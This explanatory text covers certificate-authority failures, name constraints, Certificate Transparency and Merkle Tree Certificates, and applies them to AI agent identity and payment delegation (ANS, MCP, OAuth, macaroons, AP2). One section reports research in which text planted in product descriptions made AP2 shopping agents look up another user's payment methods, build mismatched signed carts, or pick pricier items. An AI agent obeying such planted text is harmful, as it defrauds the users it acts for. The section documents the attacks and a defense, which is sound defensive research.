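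Few CAs used name constraints, partly because they had little commercial reason to offer constrained intermediates. An organization with its own constrained intermediate can issue certificates for all its subdomains without going back to the CA. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020) identifies this disincentive and poor browser support as the main obstacles. A constraint does nothing if the client ignores it, and *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) cites earlier research in which Firefox was the only major browser that checked. Browser support was improving by 2020. The standard also had a gap that let a dishonest issuer get around its constraint even when the browser did check. Kasten and colleagues add that root certificates last for many years, and that websites must replace their certificates when an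 issuing CA adopts a constraint.

The constraint also depends on whoever signs the intermediate. DigiNotar had its own root, so it would have had to limit its own business. Even then, an intruder who found the root key active could have signed a new intermediate without the limit.

Kasten and colleagues proposed that browsers set the limits themselves. A browser maker would scan the web, record the top-level domains in which each CA had signed certificates, and warn users when a CA signed one outside its recorded domains. Over six months, 99.84% of new certificates fitted the rules the team had inferred from its first scan.

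The team measured the benefit by counting the existing domains each CA could sign for and adding up the counts. The basic rule reduced that total by 75%. A stricter rule, under which the browser accepted a CA for an ending only if it had signed for more than 25 domains there, reduced it by 89%. The measure treats every CA as equally likely to fail, so the risk might fall by more or less than these figures.

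The rule would have stopped the false Google certificate, because a scan from the year before found no .com certificates signed by the DigiNotar intermediate that issued it. It would not have stopped the false Comodo certificates, because their issuer had already signed more than 25,000 .com certificates. It would not have stopped VeriSign's error either, because the certificates it issued by mistake contained a company name and no domain.

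An attacker might also try to widen a CA's limits before misusing the CA. If the browser updated its rules automatically, an attacker who had broken into a CA with no .com business could buy an ordinary certificate from it for their own .com domain. The browser would then accept that CA for all of .com. Kasten and colleagues therefore wanted a person to review each exception and approve it for one domain only.

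A domain owner can also restrict issuers, usually with CAA records, but these work only with honest CAs because the CA itself checks them. *An Empirical Survey on the Early Adoption of DNS Certification Authority Authorization* (2018) notes that the records do not protect against an insecure CA. The intruder at DigiNotar could have skipped the check.

A restriction works better when the relying party enforces it. One of the false Comodo certificates was for Mozilla's add-ons site, but the attacker could not have used the stolen account to distribute a false Firefox update. Mozilla explained that Firefox also checked whether the update server's certificate came from the issuer it expected, which was not the Comodo root involved.

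### The case for unlimited scope

Because any accepted CA can serve any site, a new one can compete for every customer on the web, as Let's Encrypt did with free certificates. If only one CA could sign for names under .example, it could charge what it liked, and if it failed, every site there would have no other CA to use. When DigiNotar failed, its customers could switch to another CA that same week.

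*TOFU and the Web* recommends that websites' renewal software switch automatically between several CAs, so that a site can survive the failure of any one of them. It also says that writing client software to expect a single issuer is a very bad practice.

Both arguments are sound, but a site needs only a few issuers to get both benefits. If relying parties accepted only three for book.example, each with the same 0.5% yearly chance of failure, the chance that at least one would fail in a given year would be about 1.5%. The chance that all three would fail in the same year would be about one in eight million, if their failures are independent. The company could choose its three from the whole market and replace any that raised its prices. The other 97 issuers add little resilience for this name, but they raise its yearly risk from 1.5% to 39%.

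Getting most of the web's certificates from a few large, careful CAs does not by itself reduce the danger. *The Size of the CA Is Not the Size of the Risk*, an episode of Root Causes, a podcast for certificate specialists, argues that a CA's risk is not proportional to the number of its active certificates. A small CA can sign for Google as easily as a large one can, so its size limits only the damage from removing it. Limiting the names a CA can sign for would also disrupt small CAs the least, because most of them sign for so few of the names they could.

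The practical difficulty is telling relying parties which three issuers the company has chosen. A registry hijack would compromise a list published in DNS, and a list published by one of the issuers would be unreliable if that issuer failed. Browser makers could deliver the lists with their updates, as they already do with root stores, but they would need a separate list for every domain.

### Who has this power over agents

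Several kinds of organization can vouch for agents. Registration authorities confirm that an agent belongs to a domain, and registry operators publish lists of agents or tools. Identity providers confirm who has logged in. Attestation services sign statements about which software a machine is running. What each of them can vouch for depends on how the system is designed.

ANS gives its issuers the broadest scope. A Registration Authority (RA) can register agents at any domain, and any payment tool that has installed a private CA's root could, by default, accept that CA's identity certificates for any of those agents. Someone who broke into the CA could therefore create a false booking agent for book.example, even if the real company had never used ANS.

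A stolen RA account could be more useful to the attacker than the CA's key, as it was at Comodo. The RA requests the certificate and writes the log entry, so the false agent would have a genuine certificate and a genuine registration. But the company publishes its own DNS records, which an intruder at the RA could not change. The payment tool could therefore detect the fraud by comparing the caller's certificate with the fingerprint in DNS. This check would not stop attackers who had taken over a registry, as in the earlier example, because they could falsify the fingerprint too.

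The danger is smaller than on the web for now, because ANS has few private roots and relying parties have to install each one themselves. At the illustrative rate of 0.5% per CA, a party that trusts one private CA faces a yearly risk of 0.5%. That risk would rise to 39%, the same as on the web, if ANS succeeded, 100 private CAs joined, and developers shipped all their roots in one standard list.

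ANS could avoid this more easily than the web, since it has no old certificates to replace and few old clients that ignore constraints. Because ANS names contain domain names, a private CA could give the booking company an intermediate certificate limited to names under book.example, and the company could use it to issue certificates for its own agents. Anyone who stole the intermediate's key could impersonate only those agents. The private CA would still need its own limit. The payment tool's operator could set one by accepting that CA only for domains that have registered through it. Limits by top-level domain would be too coarse if most agents ended up under .com.

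The MCP registry relies on a narrow issuer, GitHub, and is itself a broad one. GitHub acts as an identity provider for developers without a domain, but its logins count only for names beginning with io.github. An intruder who could forge GitHub logins could publish as io.github.maria, but not as example.book. The registry's operator enforces that limit, so an intruder at the registry could ignore it and change the download location for any server, which could affect everyone who installs servers through the registry. A client could not detect the change from the signature a publisher makes at login, because that signature covers only the current time and not the entry.

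Alibaba Cloud and CNNIC staff proposed a hierarchy in which a registry can create names only under its own suffix, as in abc.com.atiagent.cn. A registry could still register an impostor as abc.com under that suffix, so a client would have to know which registry the real abc.com uses. The Agent Root at the top approves the registries, so an intruder who broke into it could add a dishonest registry that every client would accept.

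In Web Bot Auth, the key file on book.example can authenticate only that domain's agents. But a website fetches the file over an ordinary TLS connection, and any CA in the website's root store could sign a certificate for a false copy of book.example. An attacker who had such a certificate and could divert the website's traffic could supply a false key file. A new agent protocol that relies on web certificates in this way has the same weakness, however carefully its designers limit their own issuers.

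Domain names are of little use for limiting attestation services and auditors, because one auditor may legitimately examine agents from thousands of companies. Relying parties could instead limit each issuer by type of claim. In Project NANDA's design, outside issuers sign claims about an agent's skills and audits. A payment tool could accept an issuer's claims about which software is running and ignore that issuer's claims about who owns the agent or how much it may spend.

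## Passing authority down a chain

Only the traveller, not a CA, registry or auditor, can decide how much of the traveller's money a booking agent may spend. That permission has to pass to the travel agent program, then to the booking agent, and perhaps to others the booking agent hires. Each step is a delegation, which means giving another party part of one's own authority, with or without limits.

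Identifying a caller doesn't establish whether the traveller agreed to pay. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, explains that when a program impersonates a user, whoever receives its request cannot tell the program from the user. A delegate keeps its own identity, and the receiver can see whom it acts for. A traveller who gives the travel agent program a card number and a password lets it impersonate them. The payment tool can't distinguish the program from the traveller, so it can't apply a lower limit to the program.

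### How one certificate limits the next

On the web, the holder of an intermediate certificate can pass the power to issue certificates on to further intermediates. The certificate standard, which Cooper (2008) sets out in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*, provides three limits:

| Limit | What it controls | If the CA leaves it out |
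|---|---|---|
| CA flag | Whether the key may sign other certificates at all | It may not |
| Path length | How many more intermediates may follow | Any number |
| Name constraint | Which domains the certificates below may cover | All domains |

With a path length of zero, an intermediate can sign website certificates but cannot create another issuer. Only the CA flag is safe by default, because a certificate without it carries no authority to issue others. If a CA forgets to set the other two, the intermediate can vouch for every name on the web.

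### A flag that Internet Explorer ignored

In August 2002 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike, posting as Mike Benham, reported that Internet Explorer did not check the CA flag. Benham (2002), in *IE SSL Vulnerability*, gave this chain as an example:

VeriSign → www.thoughtcrime.org → www.amazon.com

VeriSign had signed an ordinary certificate for Marlinspike's site, thoughtcrime.org. Marlinspike could use that site's key to sign a certificate for Amazon, and Internet Explorer would accept it without warning. Every signature in the chain was valid, but the thoughtcrime.org certificate did not authorize its holder to issue others. Anyone who owned a certificate for any website could therefore impersonate any other site to a victim whose connection they could intercept.

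Versions 5 and 5.5 of Microsoft's browser did not check the flag at all. Version 6 rejected the chain if the middle certificate had the flag set to "false" and marked as critical, as Thawte's certificates tended to. VeriSign usually left the field out, and version 6 then accepted the chain. Netscape 4 and Mozilla's browser did not have the flaw. Beyond Microsoft's browser, CVE Find's *CVE-2002-0862* lists Windows 98 through XP and several Microsoft programs for the Mac as affected. Agent developers also share a small number of libraries, so one missing check could affect a large part of the market.

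### TURKTRUST's accidental issuers

The Turkish CA TURKTRUST accidentally gave two customers the power to issue certificates. According to its account in SecurityWeek's *Turktrust Explains Snafu Behind Fraudulent Google Certificate*, staff had added two templates with CA powers to a test system in 2011, and the templates ended up in the live system. On 8 August TURKTRUST used them for two customers who had ordered ordinary website certificates. Two days later another order failed because a template was missing. Staff fixed the fault by replacing the whole set, but they did not notice the two certificates, and TURKTRUST passed an audit that November.

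One customer had its certificate revoked before using it. The other, apparently an office of the city of Ankara, put its certificate on a webmail server. On 6 December 2012, nearly 16 months after the mistake, the office copied the certificate and key to a new firewall that inspected encrypted traffic. Such a firewall impersonates each site a user visits, so it needs a key that can sign certificates for those sites. This one seems to have started signing automatically once it had a CA certificate, and it produced a certificate for \*.google.com the same day. Google alerted TURKTRUST on 26 December.

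Microsoft reported active attacks, while TURKTRUST said the evidence strongly suggested there had been no dishonest purpose. Nobody established whether the office knew what its certificate could do. In *Revoking Trust in Two TurkTrust Certificates*, Coates (2013) worried that the customers had not guarded the keys as an issuer would. People who think they own an ordinary website certificate have little reason to store its key in special hardware.

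Browsers had no list of intermediates to check these two against. Princeton CITP's *Turktrust Certificate Authority Errors Demonstrate The Risk of "Subordinate" Certificates* explains that an intermediate inherits its trust from the CA above it, so a browser can accept one it has never seen. If the TURKTRUST certificate that signed the two had set a path length of zero, browsers should have rejected anything the customers' keys signed.

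### CNNIC and MCS Holdings

CNNIC, the operator of .cn, also ran a CA. In March 2015 it deliberately gave an intermediate certificate to MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company that planned to become an issuer. The certificate was for testing and was valid for 23 days. CNNIC's contract allowed MCS to issue certificates only for its own domains, but the certificate contained no name constraint to enforce this limit, according to Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015).

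CNNIC gave MCS no instructions for protecting the key, so MCS put it in the system it considered most secure, a firewall that could inspect encrypted traffic. When someone on the MCS network went online, the firewall issued certificates for Google's domains and others. A company that inspects its employees' traffic normally has to set up each computer to accept the firewall's certificates. Langley (2015), in *Maintaining digital certificate security*, points out that this firewall had the full authority of a public CA, so almost every browser would have accepted its certificates.

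CNNIC's *Clarification on some media's claim* said that MCS had used the certificates only for tests in a protected laboratory, and Langley reported no sign of abuse. But only the contract restricted MCS, and browsers could not check it. Since May 2014 Mozilla had required CAs either to put technical limits on every intermediate or to disclose it publicly and have it audited. CNNIC had assured Mozilla that it complied, and then did neither for MCS's intermediate. An audit would probably have missed the certificate anyway, because the rules called for a quarterly sample of 3% of certificates, and a random sample of that size has a 97% chance of missing any particular one.

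Google and Mozilla stopped accepting new CNNIC certificates. In a similar case in 2013, part of the French government used an intermediate certificate in a firewall to inspect traffic. Mozilla responded by limiting the government's CA to .fr and 12 other French top-level domains. The browser's own code enforced that limit, so it did not depend on anyone keeping a promise.

| Case | Limit that could have stopped it | Why it didn't |
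|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | CA flag | The browser did not check it |
| TURKTRUST | Path length | It was optional, and TURKTRUST had not set it to zero |
| CNNIC and MCS | Name constraint | The limit was in a contract that browsers could not see |

### How OAuth passes permission on

Agents already delegate through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives an access token and sends it with each request. MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth.

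Suppose the booking agent hires a third program, a payment agent, to settle the hotel bill. With OAuth token exchange, permission could move along the chain like this:

1. The travel agent has a token that lets it act for the traveller, and sends it to the booking agent.
2. The booking agent sends that token to an authorization server, along with a token of its own.
3. The server checks both and issues a new token. It lists the traveller as the subject and the booking agent as the "actor".
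4. The payment agent repeats the exchange. Its token lists the payment agent as the current actor, with the booking agent and travel agent nested inside as earlier ones.

The payment tool can read this history, but the standard requires it to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Even if a known fraudster appears in the middle of the chain, the tool may not refuse the request for that reason, so the authorization server has to catch the problem earlier.

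Jones and colleagues left much else to each deployment, which may work inside one company but is harder when the three agents belong to three companies. A client can ask for a narrower token, but the server's policy determines what it gets. If the client sends no actor token, the result is impersonation. The new token is not closely tied to the old one, so revoking the traveller's original token may not stop the payment agent.

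McGuinness (2026) found that existing specifications have no consistent way to show who is acting for whom across different kinds of token, and drafted one in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*. *CAPMAS* (2026) objects to repeated trips to a central server because they become a bottleneck as chains grow.

### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

CAPMAS instead uses macaroons, which are tokens to which any holder can add a restriction, called a caveat, without contacting a server. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key. Nobody can compute the result without the key or work out the key from the result.

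The payment tool creates a token for the traveller with a secret key *K* that only it knows:

sig(0) = HMAC(*K*, token number)

Whoever adds a caveat uses the current signature as the key for the next one, and then throws the old signature away before passing the token on:

sig(i+1) = HMAC(sig(i), caveat)

At 14:00 the traveller allows the travel agent to spend up to €600. The travel agent finds that suitable rooms cost less, so it passes on authority to spend only €500, with a one-hour time limit. The booking agent chooses a hotel and limits the token to that hotel.

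| Who adds the caveat | Caveat | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller's app | Amount at most €600 | sig(1) |
| Travel agent | Amount at most €500 | sig(2) |
| Travel agent | Before 15:00 | sig(3) |
| Booking agent | Pay only hotel.example | sig(4) |

The payment agent receives the list of caveats and sig(4), and presents them to the payment tool. The tool recomputes the signatures in order, starting from *K*, and compares the last one with sig(4). It then checks the payment against the caveats. All of them must hold, so the lower amount applies.

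The payment agent might want to pay itself instead of the hotel. To delete the last caveat, it needs sig(3), which it cannot compute from sig(4). If it changes €500 to €5,000, every signature after that point changes, and it cannot compute the new ones without sig(1). It can add a caveat that allows €5,000, but the €500 caveat still applies.

A caveat restricts only those who receive the token after the caveat is added. The booking agent had sig(3), so if it kept a copy, it could pay any merchant up to €500 until 15:00. The traveller's app should therefore add the most important limits itself. The amount caveat also permits several payments of €500, so the payment tool has to record the token's first use. A thief who copies a plain macaroon can also use it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes standard ways to tie a token to its holder's key, which make a stolen copy useless.

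Only someone who knows *K* can check a macaroon. *AGENTCAP* (2026) uses a signature from each delegator instead. The verifier follows the chain back to the root and checks every signature, every limit and whether any link has been revoked. A rule for each pair of agent types caps the depth of the chain, much as a path length does. If a delegator doesn't set a limit on behavior, a default limit applies. This avoids a fault in web certificates, where omitting the path length or name constraint leaves that property unlimited.

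### When a middle agent uses its own token

Those protections work only if the agents pass the narrow token along. Suppose the booking agent has its own account with the payment tool that lets it charge any stored customer card up to €10,000, and its developer finds it simpler to use that account for everything. The booking agent then reads the traveller's narrow token but calls the payment tool using its own account.

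The payment tool receives a valid token with a €10,000 limit. The restrictions to €500, one hour and a single hotel are gone, although nobody forged anything or removed a caveat. No check fails, so nothing unusual would appear in the logs.

The same setup creates the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority to do something for a requester who isn't allowed to do it. A dishonest travel agent might ask the booking agent to change booking 8841, which belongs to someone else, and charge the card on file. The travel agent isn't authorized to charge that card, but the payment tool receives only the identity of the booking agent, which is. Better identification would not help, since the payment tool has identified its caller correctly.

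The usual remedy is for the requester to send the authority with the request. The booking agent would then charge a card only with a token that came from that card's owner. The payment tool could enforce this by refusing the booking agent's general token for customer payments. This would be somewhat less convenient for the booking company, for example when a customer asks for a change by phone and has no token to send.

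### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced, gives merchants and payment companies a signed record of what the user approved. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent can buy something while the user is away:

1. The travel agent drafts "open" mandates with constraints, such as a maximum amount, and includes its own public key.
2. The traveller approves them on a screen that no AI model may control, and that system signs them.
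3. The travel agent assembles a booking, and the merchant signs the exact contents and price.
4. The travel agent signs "closed" mandates for that booking. A hash ties them to the merchant's offer.
5. The merchant checks the purchase against the constraints, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment.

The limits reach the parties that have to enforce them, unlike CNNIC's contract, but someone still has to set them. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) examines the two sample shopping agents that come with AP2. The agent for unattended purchases sets a list of permitted payees and a price range, while the agent for purchases that a user confirms sets no constraints. AP2's own software tests confirm that an empty list of constraints produces no violations. Constraints matter less when the user approves the exact cart, but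 a developer who adapts that sample for unattended use could easily leave the list empty.

AP2 does not currently cover delegation between agents either. The open mandate contains only the travel agent's key, so the booking agent cannot sign the purchase. It could find the room and return the offer for the travel agent to sign, so that only the travel agent holds the traveller's authority. If a developer instead gave the booking agent a copy of the travel agent's private key, the booking agent would be impersonating the travel agent when it signed.

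Another rule forbids an agent from presenting a second open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it can't approve several purchases with the same permission. But AP2's security document, as Louck and colleagues quote it, treats all agents as "potential attackers", and a rule that the agent itself must follow is weak protection against an attacker. The payment company would do better to keep its own record of used mandates.

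### Flaws in working systems

Louck and colleagues showed that a merchant could turn a shopping agent into a confused deputy. Before a purchase, the agent looks up the user's payment methods by email address. The team put text into a product description that got the agent to look up another user's methods in 90% of trials with the small Gemini models that AP2's samples use by default. No mandate could have prevented this, because the lookup happens before there is a cart. In another attack, which worked in 56% of trials, the agent built a validly signed cart that did not match what the user was shown. The team's defense keeps the email address out of the agent's reach and compares each item in the cart with the original listing. It blocked both attacks without rejecting honest purchases.

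Many deployed tools lack much more basic protection. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found about 7,973 live MCP servers, 40.55% of which let anyone use their tools without logging in. Some of these may offer only public information, such as weather forecasts, so the figure doesn't show how many are dangerous. More worryingly, all 119 servers with OAuth that could be tested had at least one flaw. The study led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

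The researchers could test only these 119 servers, which may not represent the rest. Still, the developers of these servers chose a well-known standard and made mistakes in applying it, and longer chains will give them more opportunities to make mistakes.

Standards bodies have started work on payments by agents. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group for login standards, announced a working group in April and is drawing on AP2 and a Mastercard system called Verifiable Intent. EMVCo, which manages the specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents.

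### Bad purchases within the limit

A perfect chain of signed limits would still let an agent make a bad purchase. Suppose a hotel lists a room at €380 and a similar one at €495, and its description falsely states that the cheaper room is no longer available. The booking agent books the more expensive one. The payment goes to the right merchant, within the hour and under €500, but the traveller pays €115 more than necessary. If the same false statement misled the agents of 1,000 travellers, the hotel would take in an extra €115,000 without any agent exceeding its limits.

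Louck and colleagues tested this kind of attack too. A single factual claim about stock or a product's origins led the agent to choose a more expensive item in 73.3% of trials. The claim contained no instruction, so training a model to ignore hidden commands gave little protection. The attack worked on all 17 Google models tested, but succeeded in only 1.2% of trials on one of the two models from other companies. A better model may therefore help, but customers have no practical way to check how well an agent resists such claims.

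Two other analyses of AP2 reach the same conclusion about signatures. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) finds that the protocol gives strong guarantees about what an agent executes but does not constrain how it decides. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to the newer version and finds that valid mandates do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone manipulated what the agent saw beforehand.

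More detailed limits would stop some of these purchases. The traveller could require free cancellation, or set the maximum at €400. But a request such as "somewhere quiet, not too far from the old town" is hard to express as caveats, and *CAPMAS* argues that no finite list of permissions can cover everything people might ask for. Its software picks the closest matching permissions for each request, which can give an agent too much authority or too little.

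Louck and colleagues' defense cannot detect the misleading claim, because the resulting cart matches the listing. It requires the user to confirm any spending that the original request did not authorize, and stating a budget avoids extra confirmations. A traveller who set a budget of €500 would therefore not be asked to confirm the €495 room. If the budget were €400, the traveller would have to confirm the booking and could check the hotel's own page before paying the extra €95.

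## Public logs of issued certificates

Public logs help people find certificates that a CA signed by mistake. Issuers publish every credential they issue, and the people whom a false one could harm look for it in the logs. Clients accept a mistaken certificate as soon as it is signed, so an attacker may already have used it by the time anyone finds it. A payment tool with a €500 limit can refuse a larger charge before any money moves, but a CA cannot check itself in this way.

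Detecting false certificates can still limit the damage. After the 2011 break-in, DigiNotar could not list the false certificates issued from its systems, and outsiders had no public record to search. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) credits that case with prompting Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public append-only logs of web certificates.

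### How a certificate gets into a log

For book.example, the process has four steps:

1. The CA checks the domain and prepares a precertificate. This has the same contents as the final certificate, but browsers will not accept it. The CA sends it to at least two logs, which independent organizations run.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is the operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. Apple allows the logs it accepts no more than 24 hours.
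3. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate. The browser verifies them with a built-in list of log keys, and many browsers reject a certificate that lacks SCTs from two logs.
4. A monitor downloads new log entries and alerts the booking company to any certificate for book.example. The company then has to work out whether it ordered that certificate.

The browser does not contact the log during a connection, so an offline log delays nobody and its operator does not learn which sites people visit. But the browser checks only the operator's promise to publish the certificate. In the September 2026 registry hijacks, each burst of Google and YouTube certificates lasted about an hour or an hour and a half. An attacker could use a certificate for that long and stop before the log had to publish it.

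### Proving what a log contains

A log operator might also want to delete an embarrassing entry. To make deletions detectable, the log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes whose root, a single 32-byte value, depends on every entry.

Suppose a log holds eight certificates, numbered 0 to 7, and number 5 is for book.example. The log hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left. If *h5* is the hash of certificate 5 and *H45* covers certificates 4 and 5, the path from book.example to the root is:

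H45 = Hash(h4, h5)

H4567 = Hash(H45, H67)

root = Hash(H0123, H4567)

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. To prove that certificate 5 is in the log, it supplies an inclusion proof, which here consists of the hashes *h4*, *H67* and *H0123*. The client hashes the certificate, combines the result with each of these hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the signed root. To fake a proof for a missing certificate, the operator would have to find different data with the same hash, which is impractical.

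Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a billion entries, log₂(1,000,000,000) is about 29.9, so a proof needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one. Suppose a monitor saved the root, *H0123*, when the log had four certificates. When the log has eight, the operator supplies *H4567*, and the monitor checks that Hash(H0123, H4567) equals the new root. If the operator had deleted certificate 2, it could not find a value to supply that would make the hash match the new root. Other tree sizes may need more hashes, but these proofs also grow very slowly.

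### When a log shows two histories

A dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing the travel agent one that contains a false certificate for book.example and the booking company one that does not. This is called a split view. Each proof would be valid within its own tree, so neither party would notice.

Apple forbids log operators to present conflicting views, but someone still has to detect violations. If the travel agent and the booking company compared a log's signed roots for the same number of entries, a mismatch would prove that the operator had broken this rule. Requiring SCTs from two logs also helps, because an attacker would then need two operators to cooperate.

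Most clients cannot compare roots with unrelated clients, so independent witnesses can do it for them. A witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. A client accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of signatures a client requires affects how many witnesses must cheat for a split view to succeed. If there are three witnesses and the client needs one signature, the operator can show one tree to the first witness and another to the second, and the split view succeeds even though both sign honestly. If the client needs two signatures, at least one witness would have to sign both trees, which an honest witness would refuse to do. With *n* witnesses and *q* required signatures, at least 2*q* − *n* witnesses would have to cheat.

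### Eighteen months of certificates for 1.1.1.1

Logs have exposed many certificates that should not exist. In 2015 the logs revealed test certificates that Symantec had issued for Google's domains, and in 2026 Google used the logs to find other victims of the registry hijacks. Facebook reported in 2016 that its monitor had found two unexpected certificates for its domains, which a hosting company had ordered without telling Facebook's security team.

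From February 2024 to August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare uses that address for a public DNS resolver that serves millions of devices. Certificates for encrypted DNS can contain a numerical address because a device cannot look up its resolver's name before reaching the resolver. The logs contained evidence of Fina's certificates, but nobody acted on it.

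Fina told Cloudflare that it had issued the certificates for internal testing and had made an error when entering the addresses. They do look like tests, since one names a fictional company, TEST D.D., and most of the domains listed, such as test11.hr, were unregistered. But Fina had signed them with its real keys, and each was valid for a year.

Fina revoked five of the certificates within 33 minutes, so its staff either noticed those mistakes or were also testing revocation. The other seven lasted between 9 and 102 days. At least one of the twelve was valid and unrevoked on about 144 days.

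Only some software would have accepted these certificates. Microsoft's root programme, through which it decides which CAs Windows trusts, had admitted Fina, as had an EU trust service provider. Apple, Mozilla, Chrome and Android did not include it. Microsoft's customers were therefore exposed to the risk of a CA that hardly any of them needed. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog about certificate security, counted about 201 unexpired certificates from Fina and argued that the CA fell short of Microsoft's requirement to provide "broad value" to Windows customers and the internet community.

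An attacker would also have needed one of the private keys and a way to intercept a victim's traffic. Fina said it had destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence of abuse in past internet routing data, though it has no reliable way to detect an attacker between a user and its servers.

The first public objection in Cloudflare's timeline came on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate:

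| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September, 05:23 | Someone posts about a certificate on the forum Hacker News |
| 2 September, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a private report and misjudges it |
| 3 September, 02:35 | It receives a second report and misjudges that too |
| 3 September, 10:59 | Its team notices a report on a public mailing list |
| 3 September, 12:08 | Cloudflare declares an incident |
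| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft tells Cloudflare that it is blocking the certificates |
| 4 September, 06:33 | Fina revokes the last of them |

Three of the certificates were still valid on 3 September, as Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told Mozilla's security policy forum.

Cloudflare runs CT logs and a service that alerts its customers to unexpected certificates. It gave three reasons for missing these certificates. Its system did not send alerts for certificates containing IP addresses. It had not filtered its alerts well enough, and it had too many names and certificates to review by hand. Because of the noise, it had also not turned on alerts for all its domains.

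The certificates were in the logs partly by luck. Most DNS software does not require SCTs, so it would have accepted certificates that Fina had never logged. Unmitigated Risk adds that attackers can also search the logs to find small CAs with a record of mistakes.

The logs were much more useful once people looked. Cloudflare had an initial list of nine certificates 15 minutes after declaring the incident.

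### Failures and privacy

Logs can fail. In 2020 a flaw in server-management software exposed the signing key of one of DigiCert's logs. In 2021 a single wrong bit in another DigiCert log, Yeti 2022, left its signed root inconsistent with its entries. DigiCert could not correct the error, because other parties already had the signed root and any repair would have conflicted with it. Both logs had to stop accepting certificates. Using several logs keeps one failure from disabling the whole system.

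Browsers also need an up-to-date list of logs. Tong (2026), in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*, notes that Chrome and Firefox stop enforcing CT if their list is more than 70 days old. Otherwise, an old browser might reject good certificates because it did not recognize newer logs. An agent that copied this rule would silently stop checking after 70 days without an update.

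Publishing every certificate can also reveal private information. Competitors who see a certificate for beta.book.example learn that the company is testing something, and attackers learn the name of a server that may be poorly protected. The company can avoid this by using a wildcard certificate for \*.book.example, but then anyone who steals the key from the test server can impersonate any direct subdomain of book.example.

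### Certificates made from the log

Logging certificates is about to require more space, because large quantum computers could break today's signatures and the replacements are far larger. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives 64 bytes for a compact modern signature and 2,420 for one made with ML-DSA-44, a post-quantum standard. A certificate with two SCTs carries three signatures, which would take 7,260 bytes instead of 192. The logs would also need drastically more storage, according to *TrustFabric and Post Quantum* on transparency.dev, a site about transparency logs.

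Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs) need fewer signatures because they make logging part of issuance. Under CT, a CA signs a certificate and submits it to other organizations' logs. With MTCs, it issues the certificate by adding it to a log of its own:

1. The booking company applies, and the CA checks the domain as before.
2. The CA adds an entry to its log. The entry contains a hash of the company's public key instead of the key itself, and no signature.
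3. The CA signs the root of the tree, or of a section of it. That one signature covers every entry below.
4. Outside cosigners check that the log has only grown and add their own signatures. Some of them, called mirrors, also keep a copy of the log.
5. The CA sends the company the certificate, which consists of the certified information, an inclusion proof and the signatures.

An up-to-date client doesn't need the signatures. The browser maker checks and distributes the hashes of recent sections of the log in the background, so the website sends only the certified information and an inclusion proof. If a section covered four million certificates, the proof would take 22 hashes, or 704 bytes. A new certificate can't be sent without signatures until a distributed section includes it, and clients that don't receive the updates still need the signatures. Many agents connect through libraries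 that nobody updates regularly, so they would probably get the larger version with signatures.

MTCs also fix a weakness of SCTs, because the certificate contains proof that its log entry exists instead of a promise to add one. The entry can still be false, since an attacker who hijacked a registry would still pass the domain check.

Monitors can find a false entry only if they can read the log, so the choice of cosigners matters. In a preview of its rules, Google says Chrome will require a signature from the CA and one from a mirror run by a different organization. Chrome slides from 2025 on transparency.dev listed other options, including one with mirrors run by browser makers and no third-party mirrors. That option would also give the companies that choose the CAs control over the evidence about those CAs. Apple's policy has a three-cosignature rule and a seven-day validity rule, according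 to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026).

In early December 2026, MTCs are close to public use. In February, Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced that Chrome would use them in preference to traditional certificates with post-quantum signatures. The specification reached version 08 on 1 November, but IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)* still lists it as a working-group draft. On 3 December, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) reported that compatibility tests were under way and that Google was working with CAs to make MTCs available "very early next year". Most other major browsers have announced support.

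Cloudflare plans to become a CA and issue MTCs in the first quarter of 2027. Its applications to the Chrome, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla root programmes were all pending at the end of September (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). Google expects to finalize the entry requirements for its separate post-quantum root store by the third quarter of 2027, according to SecurityWeek.

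### The log behind the Agent Name Service

ANS applies the same idea to agents. Each log entry records that a Registration Authority (RA) registered a particular version of an agent at a particular domain and time. It also contains the fingerprints of the agent's certificates, the type of domain check, the domain's DNSSEC status and the RA's identity. The entry does not prove that whoever passed the domain check was the domain's rightful owner.

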